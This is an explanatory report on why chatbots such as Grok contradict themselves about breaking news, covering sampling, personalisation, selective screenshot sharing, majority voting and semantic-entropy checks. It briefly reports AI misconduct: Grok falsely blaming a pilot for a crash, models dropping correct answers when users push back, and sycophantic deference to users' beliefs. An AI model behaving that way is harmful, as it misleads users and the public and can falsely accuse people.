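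The same method would work for the airport video. Suppose an assistant calls it real in 30% of replies to neutral questions, in 50% when the user seems to believe it, and in 15% when the user seems to doubt it. If half the users believe the video and half doubt it, two people picked at random get opposite verdicts 44% of the time, compared with 42% if everyone asked neutrally. Disagreement hardly changes, but people who already believed the video now get most of the false verdicts. Counting contradictory replies would miss that, so a test also has to record how each person asked.

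### When the assistant knows who is asking

An assistant's answers may also change with personal details, even when the question is neutral. *ConsistencyAI* tested this in November 2025 by asking 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. The researchers repeated each request 100 times, each time describing a different fictional American by details such as age, sex, education and occupation. The responses had an average similarity score of 0.86 for meaning, and models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

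Grok 4's high score is compatible with the contradictory replies Grok gave on X. The test measured whether a model presented similar facts to everyone, not whether those facts were true, and most of its topics were long-running issues such as gun control and the trade deficit.

Some of the variation would have occurred even if the same person had asked every time. To check for this, the researchers gave each model one person's details 100 times with a question about genetically modified food. For 20 of the 25 models, responses to different people were less similar than repeated responses to that one person. The organisations and other named entities mentioned varied more between people for only 14 of the 25 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Personal details therefore seem to affect a response's emphasis more than which organisations or places it mentions.

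When asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, for example, Qwen3-Max began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. People who got the enforcement version averaged 39 years old, and those who got the geography version averaged 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler answers, with comparisons such as showing a library card. The simpler answers could be good teaching, and neither example necessarily involved false information.

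The descriptions of the fictional people included far more detail than most users put in a question, although an assistant with saved memories may hold similar information. A difference in emphasis also matters less for a death toll than for border policy. If officials have confirmed no deaths, users of any age should get that answer.

### Rewording a question about this morning's news

These studies do not measure how much rewording a question changes the answer when an event is a few hours old and the assistant is searching the live web. *Same Question, Different Answers* used no search, the Capital One and Maryland team searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and *ConsistencyAI* asked mostly about long-running issues.

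The problem could be worse or better for recent events. Early reports conflict, so a small change in the search terms might return a false rumour instead of an accurate page. But if only three pages about the ferry exist at 11:00, every wording may lead to the same three.

A direct test would be to send a chatbot ten neutral wordings of one question, ten times each, within a few minutes, before new evidence could appear. If 15% of pairs of replies to the same wording contradicted each other, and 25% of pairs of replies to different wordings did, rewording would have added 10 percentage points to the run-to-run variation. Repeating the test using the same saved set of pages for every reply would show how much of that increase came from the search.

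## Does disagreement do harm beyond the wrong answers in it?

Differences in sampling, search results or question wording can lead a chatbot to give two neighbours opposite verdicts on the same event. One of them has then read something false, which is harmful in itself. It is harder to tell whether the disagreement adds to the harm that the same number of false answers would do without it.

### The same average, spread differently

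Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a fake video, and each answer has a 5% chance of calling it real. If the answers are independent, about 5,000 people will be told the video is real. The standard deviation is the square root of 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 70 people, so the total will nearly always fall between 4,800 and 5,200.

If everyone instead gets the same sampled answer, as with a common random seed, either everyone or no one is misinformed about each event, but the average over many such events is again 5,000 misinformed people. Varying answers therefore add no false beliefs on average if people ask once and believe what they read.

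| For 100,000 askers and a 5% error rate | Separate answers | One shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people misinformed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| What happens in a single event | About 5,000 misinformed, give or take 70 | Nobody (95%) or everybody (5%) |
| Chance that two people get opposite verdicts | 9.5% | 0% |
| Chance that at least one person gets the false verdict | Almost 100% | 5% |
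| Chance that a misinformed person's neighbour got the right verdict | 95% | 0% |

Two assistants that mislead the same number of people on average may not do equal harm, because harm need not be proportional to the number of people misled. If an assistant wrongly tells drivers that a bridge is open after an earthquake, 5,000 of them turning up may be a nuisance, while 100,000 could block ambulances. In that case, errors made separately for each driver are safer than one error repeated to all of them.

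With a false accusation, however, separate answers are more dangerous than a shared one, because one violent reader may be enough to cause a tragedy. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, recalls that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. If a large crowd gets separate answers, somebody will almost certainly read such a claim, whereas there is a 95% chance that nobody will if everyone gets the same answer.

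### When people compare answers

If q is the chance of a false verdict, two people who ask separately get opposite verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), the chance that exactly one of the two verdicts is false. This probability is 9.5% at q = 0.05 and about 45% at q = 0.34, roughly the share of early replies that confirmed damage in the airport video. It is highest, at 50%, when the assistant is right half the time.

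Contradictions are easier to find in a public thread. If each reply is independently right with probability q, the chance that k replies include both verdicts is 1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ, or 40% for ten replies at a 5% error rate. Someone reading a busy thread may therefore conclude that the assistant is hopeless even though it is right 95% of the time.

If the 100,000 people compared answers in pairs, about 4,750 pairs would disagree, each with one person who is right and one who is wrong. The disagreement would warn the misinformed person, but it would also give the other person a reason to doubt a true answer. If each of these pairs tossed a coin to decide which answer to believe, an average of 5,000 of the 100,000 people would still be misinformed.

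Comparing answers helps only if people can choose between them better than by chance, for example by checking a source. Grok's replies often do not provide one. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of its answers to verification requests named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Asking until the wanted answer comes

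A person who wants a particular answer can ask again if the first reply doesn't give it. If each attempt has probability q of producing the wanted reply, the chance of getting it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.05, fourteen attempts bring the chance to 51%, and 45 bring it to 90%. At q = 0.34, two attempts bring it above 50%.

A crowd can get the same result without anyone asking repeatedly. If the chatbot says the video is real 5% of the time, and a hundred people who want it to be real each ask once, the chance that at least one of them gets that reply is over 99%. That person can post a screenshot, and the 95 or so who got the opposite reply can keep quiet.

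A rare answer can easily become common among the screenshots people post. Of a thousand people who ask, about 50 read "real" and 950 read "fabricated". If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second post their reply, there will be ten "real" screenshots and nine or ten "fabricated" ones. The verdict given in 5% of the replies will then make up about half of what other people see.

Readers are misled because they don't know how the poster chose the screenshot. Suppose a reader thinks the video is equally likely to be real or fake, and knows the assistant is right 95% of the time. If the screenshot shows a "real" reply from the poster's only attempt, the reader should be 95% confident that the video is real. But if the poster was willing to ask up to 14 times, they would get a "real" reply about half the time even if the video were fake, so the reader should be only 66% confident. If the poster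 was willing to ask up to 45 times, that falls to 53%, and the screenshot provides almost no evidence.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about a single user. If an assistant chooses examples that fit what the user already believes, a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. With screenshots, the poster chooses the examples, but the reader makes the same mistake of taking them for a fair sample.

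The re-asking formula assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts in new chats roughly are, unless they all rely on the same misleading page, but attempts within a long conversation are not. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites the FlipFlop experiment, in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In the paper's own tests, challenges without an argument made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking again corrected it. Within one conversation, a user who wants the model to abandon a true answer may therefore need fewer attempts than the formula predicts, and a user who has received a false answer may not get it corrected by asking again.

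### What people have done with Grok's replies

People use chatbot replies as evidence against each other in arguments. In June 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on the floor in Los Angeles. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, a user accused him of "sharing fake photos" and cited a screenshot of a Grok reply. By early 2026 the practice was common enough to parody. IBTimes UK's *'Even Grok' Trend Floods X as Users Worldwide Share Viral Jokes* describes people baiting Grok with absurd requests and posting its deadpan replies as "proof".

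Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 interactions with Grok from August to November 2025 and classed 18.9% of them as attempts to support the user's argument. Many of the requests for support began with phrases such as "isn't it the case that". Some users quoted an earlier Grok reply that suited them instead of asking again. One user repeatedly requested lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19 and used the lists to build a case.

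Selective sharing is well documented, but deliberately re-asking a question to get a different verdict remains mostly hypothetical. None of these examples shows a person repeating one question until the verdict changed and then posting only the last reply. The airport uploader did nearly the opposite, since his challenge to ask Grok backfired in public.

It would also be hard to detect, because nobody else sees the discarded replies in a private chat, and even on X they can disappear. When Mei and colleagues returned to Grok's replies after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of them. Spot checks showed that when a reply was missing, the user's question was usually missing too. People delete posts for many reasons, but a user who dislikes a verdict can apparently remove it by deleting the question.

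Most people probably don't go to this trouble. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 76.8% of the users in their sample called on Grok only once. The true share must be lower, because a random sample misses many of a user's other requests. Still, a few determined users are enough to do harm if their screenshots spread. Grok's replies get a median of 20 views after two days, but the posts that start the conversations get a median of about 39,000.

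### Inconsistency as a failure in its own right

People ask an assistant about a breaking event because they can't easily check the facts themselves. Anyone who sees two conflicting replies has to decide which to trust, and they wanted the assistant to do that for them. On this view, a service that gives the public conflicting answers has failed even if most of its answers are right.

People who see only one reply have a different problem, because they can't tell from it that someone else may get the opposite answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed AI answers with a moderately confident tone changed people's minds most. A false reply can have both qualities, as Grok's answers about the bombed school in Minab did.

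Users may also misunderstand why answers vary. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot, with an average age of 25. They often blamed their own prompts when Copilot didn't give them what they wanted. A few saw the results as a lottery. Someone who blames their own wording is unlikely to suspect that a confident answer depended partly on chance. However, the study was small, and its tasks did not concern breaking news.

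The disagreement also makes false verdicts available on more subjects. Two assistants could each be wrong 5% of the time across a hundred viral posts. If the first is wrong about the same five posts for everyone, asking it repeatedly will never produce a false verdict on the other 95. If the second has a 5% chance of error on every post, a determined partisan can keep asking until it endorses a falsehood about any of the hundred, and the endorsement will be a genuine reply.

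Contradictory replies can even help both sides of a dispute. Each side can produce a screenshot from the same assistant and dismiss the other's without explaining it, because both know that the assistant contradicts itself. The assistant can then no longer settle the argument, even when the evidence is clear.

### Only accuracy matters

Someone who cares only about accuracy can accept the arithmetic and still regard variability as a symptom of error. Every contradiction contains a false answer, so an assistant that stopped making errors would also stop contradicting itself. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of misinformed people from 5,000 to 1,000, and the chance of opposite verdicts from 9.5% to 2%. A partisan would need 69 attempts instead of 14 to have an even chance of getting the false reply.

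Removing only the variation could leave an average of 5,000 people misinformed. It would also hide the remaining errors, so a company that rewarded its engineers for consistency might get an assistant that repeated the same wrong answers.

In the example of the hundred viral posts, the varying assistant can give a false verdict on any post, but it tells most people the truth about every one. The steady assistant gives a false verdict on five of the posts to everyone who asks about them. Indicator takes a similarly mixed view of Grok, whose assessments may be more right than wrong at scale even though it has spread false claims about several attacks and killings.

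Improving accuracy is the better remedy where possible. But the claim that only accuracy matters holds only if people ask the chatbot themselves and believe its answer. Most people who see a screenshot of a reply neither asked the question nor chose which reply to share. If partisans share replies selectively, two assistants with the same error rate can leave the public with different numbers of false beliefs. Nobody has measured that difference, but most replies reach few people, which suggests it is modest outside a few viral cases.

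### What variation is good for

Disagreement can also reveal that the assistant does not have good evidence. If ten people ask whether anyone died on the ferry and receive four different death tolls, the spread shows the assistant's uncertainty better than any single reply does. An assistant that gave all ten the same invented figure would hide that uncertainty.

When errors are independent, people who receive a wrong answer can also be corrected by others who received the right one. At a 5% error rate, someone with the false verdict who asks a neighbour has a 95% chance of hearing the right one. If everyone has received the same false answer, comparing notes makes it more convincing. The problem is worse if many products make the same error, because checking a second assistant then won't reveal it.

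But most of these benefits depend on people seeing more than one answer, which seldom happens in private chats. When each person sees only one answer, nobody can use the information in the disagreement. Disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that the chatbot repeats to everyone, such as an outdated death toll.

### The argument that assistants rebuild shared facts

In early 2026, the writer Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams argued that chatbots could reverse some of the damage social media has done to public agreement about facts. Their argument depends on chatbots giving different people much the same answer.

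In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. Matthews puts social media in the first group, because its algorithms tailor what each person sees, and American network television in the second. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to the three networks' newscasts. Matthews groups language models with television because they learn from similar text and behave basically the same way for everyone until a user adds context.

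Matthews's main example is the killing of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When users asked Grok, it contradicted Musk, whose company makes it, and Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

Williams adds that chatbots shift influence back towards experts. Matthews quotes him as saying, "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

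Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this effect to last. The first is that AI companies want to sell their models to law firms and banks, which will not pay for a model that gets facts wrong, and it is hard to make a model that is accurate at work but unreliable on politics. The second is that chatbots are endlessly patient, and a person can give up a mistaken belief in a private chat without the humiliation of conceding a point to a sneering expert in public.

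Matthews considers it unlikely that calls to the same model would diverge deeply on something as basic as "what is depicted in this picture". The airport video is a counterexample, since Grok's replies about what it showed reversed within a minute. The Good case was different because several news organisations were examining footage and eyewitness accounts, so a search could find real evidence. Answers may well converge in most cases once such evidence exists. Vasilyev's tests on past presidential decisions fit this explanation, since reversals between runs were rare. In the first hours of an event, evidence is usually thin, and a shared account may not have formed yet.

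The evidence that different products agree is also weaker than it first appears. In the finding Vox relies on, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only a narrow majority of posts and strongly disagreed on about one in seven. Their agreement also doesn't make them right. Glauser reports that the bots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading.

Critics also worry that models tell people what they want to hear. UnHerd objects that John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* ignores this tendency in his version of the argument, and Matthews names it as his own main doubt. If models deferred to each user's beliefs, they would divide people along existing lines, which would entrench a dispute more than random errors would. However, Mei and colleagues saw little of this in Grok's public replies and found that it frequently maintained its factual claims when users objected.

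Even successful convergence has drawbacks. The television networks that Matthews describes also narrowed debate. In 1961, for example, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the civil rights campaigners known as Freedom Riders. Vox warns of "the bad kind of consensus", in which shared answers make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect, or a government forces the major assistants to repeat its version of events.

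The survey experiment in which chatbot fact-checks made Americans' beliefs more accurate supports the idea that people move towards what chatbots tell them. Consistency is therefore valuable when the answers are right. If a third of the people who ask about a video get the opposite verdict from the rest, the same influence moves the two groups' beliefs apart.

### How people react to contradictory AI answers

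In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people react when an AI contradicts itself. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT had sometimes answered the United Kingdom, which was correct, and sometimes Germany. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three passages based on these replies and answered again.

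People nearly always followed a single passage or passages that agreed, but fewer followed the majority when three passages split two to one.

| Participants' first answer | What they then read | How many adopted the passages' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Only false passages | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two false passages and one true one | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | Only true passages | 36 of 38 (95%) |
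| Wrong | Two true passages and one false one | 27 of 38 (71%) |

Disagreement therefore kept similar proportions of people from accepting a false answer and from accepting a true one. The groups are small, but the pattern resembles the earlier arithmetic, in which each contradiction leads one person to doubt a false answer and another to doubt a true one.

On average, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same on factual questions as people who read matching ones. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were true, conflict raised scores slightly, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Some participants wrote that the differences had made them stop and read more carefully. The gain appeared with two passages but not with three, where some people went with the majority. Conflict also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability by about 0.16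 standard deviations, which is harmful if the AI is usually right but useful if people trust it too much.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed each of 19 people at a university a single GPT-4 answer in some rounds and ten at once in others. They found no significant effect on trust in the questionnaires, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, several participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability. One thought differing answers showed how much the model knew.

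A logic puzzle in the paper shows why agreement can be a poor guide. It asked which of three women has an elder brother. Of the ten answers the paper prints, eight begin by naming Keira, the oldest child in her family, and only two begin with the correct name, Clarissa.

In both experiments, people saw the conflicting answers side by side and knew that one system had produced them. Lee and colleagues also told participants why they would see several passages. An ordinary user asking about a breaking event gets one reply and no explanation. The results therefore support deliberately showing people several answers more than they support giving each person a different one.

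### What research on human sources adds

Older research on conflicting advice from people and institutions is less favourable to disagreement. In 2014, the health communication researcher Rebekah Nagler found that Americans who had seen more contradictory coverage of foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition. Confused people were more inclined to dismiss nutrition advice in general, including advice that experts did not dispute. The study was a survey, so it could not show that the coverage caused the confusion, but later experiments that randomly assigned conflicting health stories have had similar results.

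Contradictory replies about one video could make people doubt true reports about the rest of a war, if findings about fact-checking also apply to chatbots. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 papers, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news, and a set of survey experiments in which measures that reduced belief in false information also made factual information seem less credible. Some people might therefore reject both contradictory verdicts, and a count of false answers would not include the mistaken beliefs that result.

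In its crisis-communication guidance, which draws on experience with human audiences, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials to coordinate so that the public hears consistent messages, and to admit what they don't yet know. In the ferry case, everyone who asks at 11:00 should hear that no deaths are confirmed and that the figure may change. The later announcement of two deaths will then look like an update rather than a contradiction.

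These findings may not fully apply to chatbots. Nutrition coverage reaches the same person repeatedly over years, while most chatbot users never see the reply that contradicts theirs. People can also attribute a disagreement between two doctors to different evidence or interests. When one assistant gives both answers, some users may blame the product and keep trusting doctors and journalists, while others, like the Copilot users, may blame their own question. Public chatbot replies on X are the closest match to the research on human sources, because the same audience can see both verdicts under one post.

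## Does it help to sample several answers and take the majority?

The company that runs the assistant can generate several answers to a question before replying, then either send the most common one or treat disagreement among them as a warning. Users who see only one answer can't make this comparison.

### Voting on arithmetic problems

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the voting method and called it self-consistency. Researchers already knew that models solved more arithmetic problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. They usually combined such prompts with greedy decoding, which produces a single line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues replaced that with three steps:

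1. Give the model the question and the worked examples.
2. Sample many replies at random, each with its own line of reasoning. The main experiments used 40.
3. Ignore the reasoning, collect the final answers, and return the most frequent one.

Sampling several answers and taking the majority raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gains on common-sense questions were smaller, for example from 79.0% to 80.7% on one set. Weighting replies by the probability the model assigned them made almost no difference, because it assigned similar probabilities to good and bad reasoning.

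Voting avoids a weakness of greedy decoding, which can return a minority answer. In the earlier example of a reply with three possible openings, greedy decoding gave everyone the answer that the video was real, although 60% of sampled replies would have been "fabricated". With enough samples, a majority vote returns "fabricated".

The method also assumes that correct lines of reasoning agree with each other more often than incorrect ones. If 40% of the samples reach the right sum and the rest are spread over twenty different wrong sums, the right answer wins easily. But a false rumour about a breaking event can lead many samples to the same wrong answer.

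PaLM is long out of date, but voting is still in use. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a guide for life scientists, lists it among the core techniques. The gains can be modest. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026), a vote among three samples raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a fairly small open model, from 46.2% to 48.2% on 500 questions that require combining facts, a difference within the margin of error.

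### What a vote does to a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose each sample independently has probability p of giving the right verdict, and there are only two possible verdicts. With an odd number of samples k, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

Here j is the number of correct samples, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k samples are correct. With five samples and p = 0.70, the chances of three, four and five correct answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. These add up to about 0.84, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. With p = 0.40, the same sum is 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

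| Samples per user | Right verdicts, if one sample is right 70% of the time | Chance that two users get opposite verdicts | Right verdicts, if one sample is right 40% of the time | Chance that two users get opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| 15 | 95% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 25 | 98% | 3% | 15% | 26% |

With more samples, the majority vote converges on the model's most probable verdict. Different users then get contradictory answers less often, whether that verdict is true or false, but errors become rarer only if it is true. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect when the verdict depended on one token. Voting also has this effect when the verdict follows a long chain of reasoning, and it doesn't require access to the temperature setting.

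If Grok's early replies about the airport video had been independent draws with a 34% chance of confirming damage, taking the majority of five replies would have cut that chance to 22%. That would have helped, but two people asking would still have gotten opposite answers about a third of the time.

Polling several different models isn't necessarily better. In one of Jourlin's comparisons, a vote that added eight other models to a small, specially trained one scored 44.6%, less than Phi-4 alone, and cost about 50 times as much. The models' answers were often too scattered for the right one to win.

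### Why breaking news is a hard case

The formula assumes that samples err independently, which isn't true of samples based on the same mistaken page. In the earlier ferry example, 30% of searches also returned a report of last year's accident, and in those searches the share of "three dead" answers rose from 5% to 80%. A company could take a majority vote in two ways.

| Method | Users who read "three dead" | Chance that two users get opposite verdicts |
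|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 27.5% | 40% |
| One search, then a vote among five answers | 28.3% | 41% |
| Five separate searches, then a vote among their answers | 13.2% | 23% |

Taking the majority of several answers makes the result slightly less accurate if all the answers are based on the same set of pages. It removes nearly all the errors made with good pages, but also most of the right answers reached by luck with bad ones. Running a new search for each of five answers halves the number of false results, because most of the searches usually avoid the old report.

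Fresh searches help only while accurate pages are easier to find than misleading ones. If 70% of searches returned the old report, 57.5% of single answers would be wrong, and a majority vote over five searches would be wrong 64% of the time. In the first hours of an event, a rumour may well appear on more pages than the truth.

Voting can also delay a correct update. Just after the harbour authority announces two deaths, perhaps 30% of searches find the announcement and the rest return older reports. About 30% of users would get the new toll from a single search, but only 16% would get it from a majority vote among five searches. A vote gives every answer equal weight, although one official announcement should outweigh any number of older pages.

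Jourlin's data also show that voting can reject a right answer. At least one of Phi-4's three samples was right on 56.8% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 48.2%. A better way of choosing among the samples could therefore improve accuracy more than voting did. For a breaking event, that might mean comparing the dates and origins of the pages used for each answer.

### Counting answers written in sentences

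Wang and colleagues could count votes by comparing numbers or multiple-choice letters. An assistant writes sentences, so the count has to treat "nobody has died" and "there were no fatalities" as the same vote.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) tests a method in which a model writes several replies, usually eight, then receives them all in one prompt and is told to select the most consistent one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. An automatic judge trained on human ratings scored the answers.

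On maths problems, where votes can be counted, the answers the model selected were nearly as accurate as those chosen by majority vote. More samples did not always help. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the researchers increased the number of replies from eight to sixteen, perhaps because models of the time were poor at counting and handling long prompts. Chen and colleagues considered eight a good compromise between accuracy and cost.

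Another method is to sort the answers into groups by meaning and count the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, and uses a second language model to check. This can be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the check separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, although both were right.

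Strictness is partly an advantage in the ferry case, because "no deaths are confirmed" doesn't imply "nobody died", and at 11:00 only the first is known to be true. But the company then has to decide how to count answers that give no verdict. Suppose the answer is "three dead" in two of five samples and "unconfirmed" in the other three. "Unconfirmed" wins if every sample counts, but "three dead" wins two to none if the software discards the samples without a verdict.

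### What it costs

Taking five samples means paying for five replies, but the pages the model reads need not cost five times as much. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI charges developers $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 per million cached input tokens, and $40 per million output tokens. If the pages for one question total 10,000 tokens and each reply, including its reasoning, totals 1,000, a single reply costs 12 cents. A vote among five replies to the same pages costs about 30 cents if the caching works, and a vote among replies to five separate sets of pages costs 60 cents. These figures exclude any charge for the searches.

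The cheaper vote is the one that didn't help in the ferry example.

The delay grows less than the amount of computation, because a server can generate the five replies at the same time. The user still has to wait for the slowest reply and for the comparison. The assistant also can't show its answer word by word, because it can't identify the majority answer until it has compared the replies.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

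A vote discards information. Whether the samples split three to two or agree unanimously, the user receives the same confident text. Semantic entropy is a way to measure the split. Once the software has grouped the answers by meaning, it computes

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simpler, "discrete" version of the method, p(c) is just the share of samples in the group, so it works even if a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

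Suppose an assistant answers the ferry question ten times. It reports no deaths six times, three deaths three times and one death once. The entropy of these answers is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.30 bits. It would be 0.47 bits if nine answers had agreed and one had not, and zero if all ten had agreed.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which entropy is more useful than a vote. A small model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. A vote would have returned D, but the right answer was B. The entropy of the answers was 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options, which would have indicated that D was little better than a guess.

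In its developers' tests on five sets of questions and six open models, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for the alternatives. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Refusing to answer the questions with the highest entropy made the models more accurate on the rest.

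The researchers gave the models no source texts, because models that had the texts made too few mistakes to study. The score therefore doesn't show how well the method works after a search, when an assistant's errors may come from the pages it read.

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, proposes using semantic entropy to check replies live. A service could withhold a reply with high entropy or pass the question to a stronger model. Jourlin tested a similar procedure based on simple agreement among the samples. Phi-4 answered each question five times, and the system kept its answer if at least four of the five matched, which happened on 54.6% of the questions. A second model took over on the 33.6% with moderate agreement, and the system marked the remaining 11.8% as uncertain.

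Using disagreement to choose which questions to pass to a second model raised accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 49.6% for a five-sample vote by Phi-4 alone. Passing on the same share of questions at random gave 52.4%, so half of the gain came from adding a second model and the other half from using disagreement to identify doubtful questions.

### Errors that don't vary

When a model repeats the same wrong answer, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method treats the answer as reliable. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example of this with five identical wrong replies. Semantic entropy's developers said from the start that it would not catch such errors, so the practical question is how common they are.

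Consistent wrong answers are common on questions that invite popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored only 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers varied more on average, but the difference was too small to be a reliable signal.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five small open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They looked for near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. On about 22,000 factual questions, the models made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors after that training as before. When the researchers sampled the questions behind these errors ten more times, the models repeated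 the same false name every time for 68.4% of the errors. Remedies such as voting, an entropy threshold and asking the model to correct itself removed at most about 8% of the near-certain errors.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on the raw models but 0.51, no better than chance, on the trained ones. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the original 0.79, which also came from models trained as assistants. The newer test sampled at a lower temperature, which hides some of the variation. Near-certain errors were also a minority, making up about 13% of all errors for Qwen3-8B, one of the trained models. The results make it doubtful that the original score holds for every assistant, but they don't show that the method has stopped working.

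Other recent results are mixed. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy performed close to chance on two sets of four-option questions. But in a test with corrupted inputs, semantic entropy slightly outperformed the paper's own method for one model on open trivia questions.

Long replies cause a further problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run with those that followed. The later claims were nearly four times as common, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. A likely reason is that a model continues from what it has already written. Once a reply has placed the bombed school in Peshawar, the text that follows will tend to fit Peshawar, however often the software resamples it. A check on a breaking event should therefore test the main verdict in fresh replies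 before checking the supporting details.

Across all 500 questions in Jourlin's study, agreement among a model's samples was a useful sign of accuracy. Jourlin also describes an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement is a sign of error, in a set of 181 questions that models had already failed. One model was right on 21% of these questions when its samples agreed strongly and 31% when they agreed moderately. But selecting questions that models tend to get wrong also selects those where they agree on a wrong answer.

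For news, how the samples are drawn matters here too. If ten answers are generated from the same set of pages and all repeat the same rumour, the entropy is zero. Running a separate search for each answer might turn up sources that contradict the rumour, unless no such sources are available.

### Saying "unconfirmed" when the samples split

A company could have its assistant give a verdict only when at least four of five sampled answers agree, and otherwise say the matter is unconfirmed. If the samples are independent and each gives one of two verdicts, the results depend on how often a single sample is right.

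| Chance that one sample is right | Users who read the right verdict | Users who read the wrong verdict | Users who read "unconfirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.7% | almost 0% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 33.7% | 57.6% |
| 5% | almost 0% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The stricter rule has little downside on easy questions and does not prevent steady errors. It makes the most difference between these extremes. When each answer has a 70% chance of being right, a simple majority vote would give 16.3% of users the wrong verdict. The stricter rule cuts this to 3.1%, sparing 13.2% of users a false verdict, but it gives 44.1% an unhelpful reply, including 30.9% who would otherwise have received the right verdict. The rule is therefore worthwhile if a false verdict does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an unhelpful reply. That is plausible for a false accusation of murder,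 but less so for a question about which film won a prize last night.

The rule also makes users' answers differ more often, though less seriously. If 70% of sampled answers give one verdict and the rest give the opposite, two users who each get one sampled answer receive opposite verdicts 42% of the time. Under the rule, they receive opposite verdicts 3% of the time, but in another 49% of cases one user gets a verdict and the other gets "unconfirmed".

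Much of the downside depends on how the assistant words its reply. If it says only "I can't verify this", people may look for an answer among the rumours. Grok's replies about General Qaani were like this. They were consistent and defensible but didn't mention the April Fool's joke. A better reply about the ferry would say that the harbour authority had announced no deaths as of 11:00, and that reports of three dead seem to come from an accident last year.

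### How often models guess

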